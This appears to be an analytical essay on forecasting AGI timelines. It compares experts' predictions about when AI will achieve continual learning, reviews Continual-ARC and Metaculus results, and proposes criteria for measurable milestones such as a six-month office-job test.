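| Forecaster | Forecast | Apparent view of *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 for AI that learns on the job like a person | High, at least for replacing most office workers |
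| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 for the same ability | Unclear, and less important because he expects automated research to deliver it |
| Khoja, October 2025 | AGI score above 95%: 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 | 1, by definition |
| Douglas, for 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | Not stated |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A "good chance" within one to two years | Low, since existing methods "may just be enough" |

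Khoja's *q* follows from the scoring, which caps a system without long-term memory storage at 90%. To pass 95%, a system needs more than half the marks for memory, even if it gets full marks on everything else. His 50% forecast for 2028 therefore implies at least a 50% chance of that much continual learning by then, and his 80% forecast for 2030 implies at least an 80% chance.

Khoja and Hiscott sort the missing abilities by the size of the advance each one needs. They expect ordinary engineering to fix most of them, including weak visual reasoning and invented facts. They think continual learning needs a "standard breakthrough", about as big as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models and smaller than the transformer. In a later note on the essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the essay's forecast dates.

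Patel also thinks continual learning matters a great deal, so he and Khoja seem to disagree mainly about *c*. But they may disagree less than their dates suggest, because scoring 50% on a set of memory tests is a much lower standard than matching a human video editor after six months.

Amodei disagrees with Patel about both *q* and *c*. When Patel interviewed him, Amodei gave roughly even odds that an AI would match the experienced video editor within one to three years, and he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten. His doubts were mostly about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel, rather than learning on the job.

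Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest prediction, which Transformer reports alongside Google's Nested Learning. In this approach, some of a model's weights update quickly while others change slowly to protect old knowledge. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the approach wasn't a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Nested Learning's lead author also doubted that it was enough.

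By November 2026, Douglas's prediction looked unlikely to come true in the sense Patel has in mind. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests whether a model gets cheaper to run as it gains experience with ARC puzzles and games, by comparing it with a copy whose memory is reset. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost 37% less to run than the reset copy on familiar ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 13% less on familiar ARC-AGI-3 games. It saved nothing on new puzzles or games, so it had kept some answers but hadn't become any better at the puzzles.

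This is one model with fairly simple memory methods, and a laboratory could have something better that it hasn't released. Douglas also didn't say what would count as "satisfying", so someone who thinks good notes are enough could argue that he was partly right.

Matching the sample efficiency of the best human learners is probably a milestone beyond AGI, so a forecaster who waits for it would wait too long. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ computer operations in a lifetime, and that training runs will soon use 10²⁷, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If AI could learn as efficiently as the best human learners with a similar amount of computing power, existing hardware would make it vastly superhuman almost at once. He expects AI to automate AI research completely before it learns that efficiently.

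Two people can also give the same forecast for very different reasons, and readers can't see the difference unless *q* is stated. Suppose both think there is a 60% chance that everything else will be ready by the end of 2028. One is sure AGI requires continual learning and thinks it is 90% likely to be solved if the rest is ready. The other thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI requires it (*q* = 0.2) and a 50% chance that it will be solved if the rest is ready (*c* = 0.5). Both forecast 54%. If it became clear in 2028 that continual learning was still years away, the first person's forecast would have to drop to nearly zero, while the second could still expect AGI fairly soon.

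### A date that moved later

The Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" has recently moved later, although AI has become much more capable. Metaculus's question list of July 2026 gave August 2028. Earlier, according to Sarma and colleagues, this forecast and that of a stricter companion question had moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025.

One hypothesis is that the question's odd criteria no longer measure what they were meant to. When Metaculus wrote the question, learning an old video game from limited play may have seemed a reasonable sign of general ability. Developers now have little commercial reason to make their best model do this, and the question can't resolve until someone runs the test. The date might then depend mostly on when someone bothers to try. No comments from the forecasters themselves support this hypothesis.

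Another, simpler explanation is that the forecast date for an event tends to move later as time passes without it happening. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event is equally likely in each year from 2025 to 2030. The median is the end of 2027. If nothing happens in 2025 or 2026, the remaining probability is spread equally over 2027 to 2030, and the median moves to the end of 2028, even though the forecaster hasn't become more pessimistic about AI.

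Better models should push the date in the other direction, so this effect may not explain everything. The earlier fall from 50 years to five also shows that a forecast with unusual criteria can still respond to progress, since Sarma and colleagues saw the same shift in questions that include robotics. Metaculus could test the hypothesis by adding the same question without the video game. If the two dates were far apart, much of the delay would come from the game.

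### Choosing a better milestone

A useful milestone has to be measurable, which rules out "solved in a satisfying way". "Human-level sample efficiency" is almost as hard to measure. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that it is a crude label for a mix of abilities, and asks whether learning to drive, finding the rule in an ARC puzzle, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a hard mathematical problem are the same skill. A forecaster should choose one of these and specify how much practice the system is allowed.

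Sarma and colleagues recommend revising a forecast in response to concrete, observable triggers, such as AI completing without help software projects that last several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither trigger requires a theory of what AGI needs. The second trigger's reliability depends on how people measure automation, which is a weakness while laboratories rate their own models.

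The milestone should also be hard to pass without the ability it is meant to test. In a small trial in *Continual-ARC*, a system saved programs for games it had played, then used them to win on its last six visits to one game and its last four to another without calling the model. This is very efficient, but closer to storing answers than to learning. Testing on new games prevents a system from passing this way. Before publishing a milestone, its designers should try to describe the dumbest system that could pass, and change the test if that system obviously isn't what they had in mind.

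Finally, a forecaster should say why AGI needs the ability. The best argument for continual learning is that many jobs depend on facts that don't exist until the work begins. Such an argument is much harder to make for an Atari game. Stating the argument also lets people see what would count against it. For continual learning, that would be an assistant that keeps nothing between tasks and still does the job as well as an experienced employee.

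A milestone for office work could meet all three conditions. An employer would give an AI assistant a real job for six months, while an identical copy did the same work but had its memory wiped every night. In the last month, both would get new tasks from that job, and the employer would grade the results without knowing which assistant produced them. The first assistant would pass if its lead over the copy were at least as large as an experienced employee's lead over a competent new hire.

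This test would be slow and expensive, and developers would probably release a better model before it finished. Saved notes would count as learning, which seems right because the argument for necessity is about what information the assistant has, not where it is stored. The copy's results would be just as informative, because if it matched the experienced employee despite forgetting everything each night, that job wouldn't require continual learning, and forecasters would have a reason to lower *q*.
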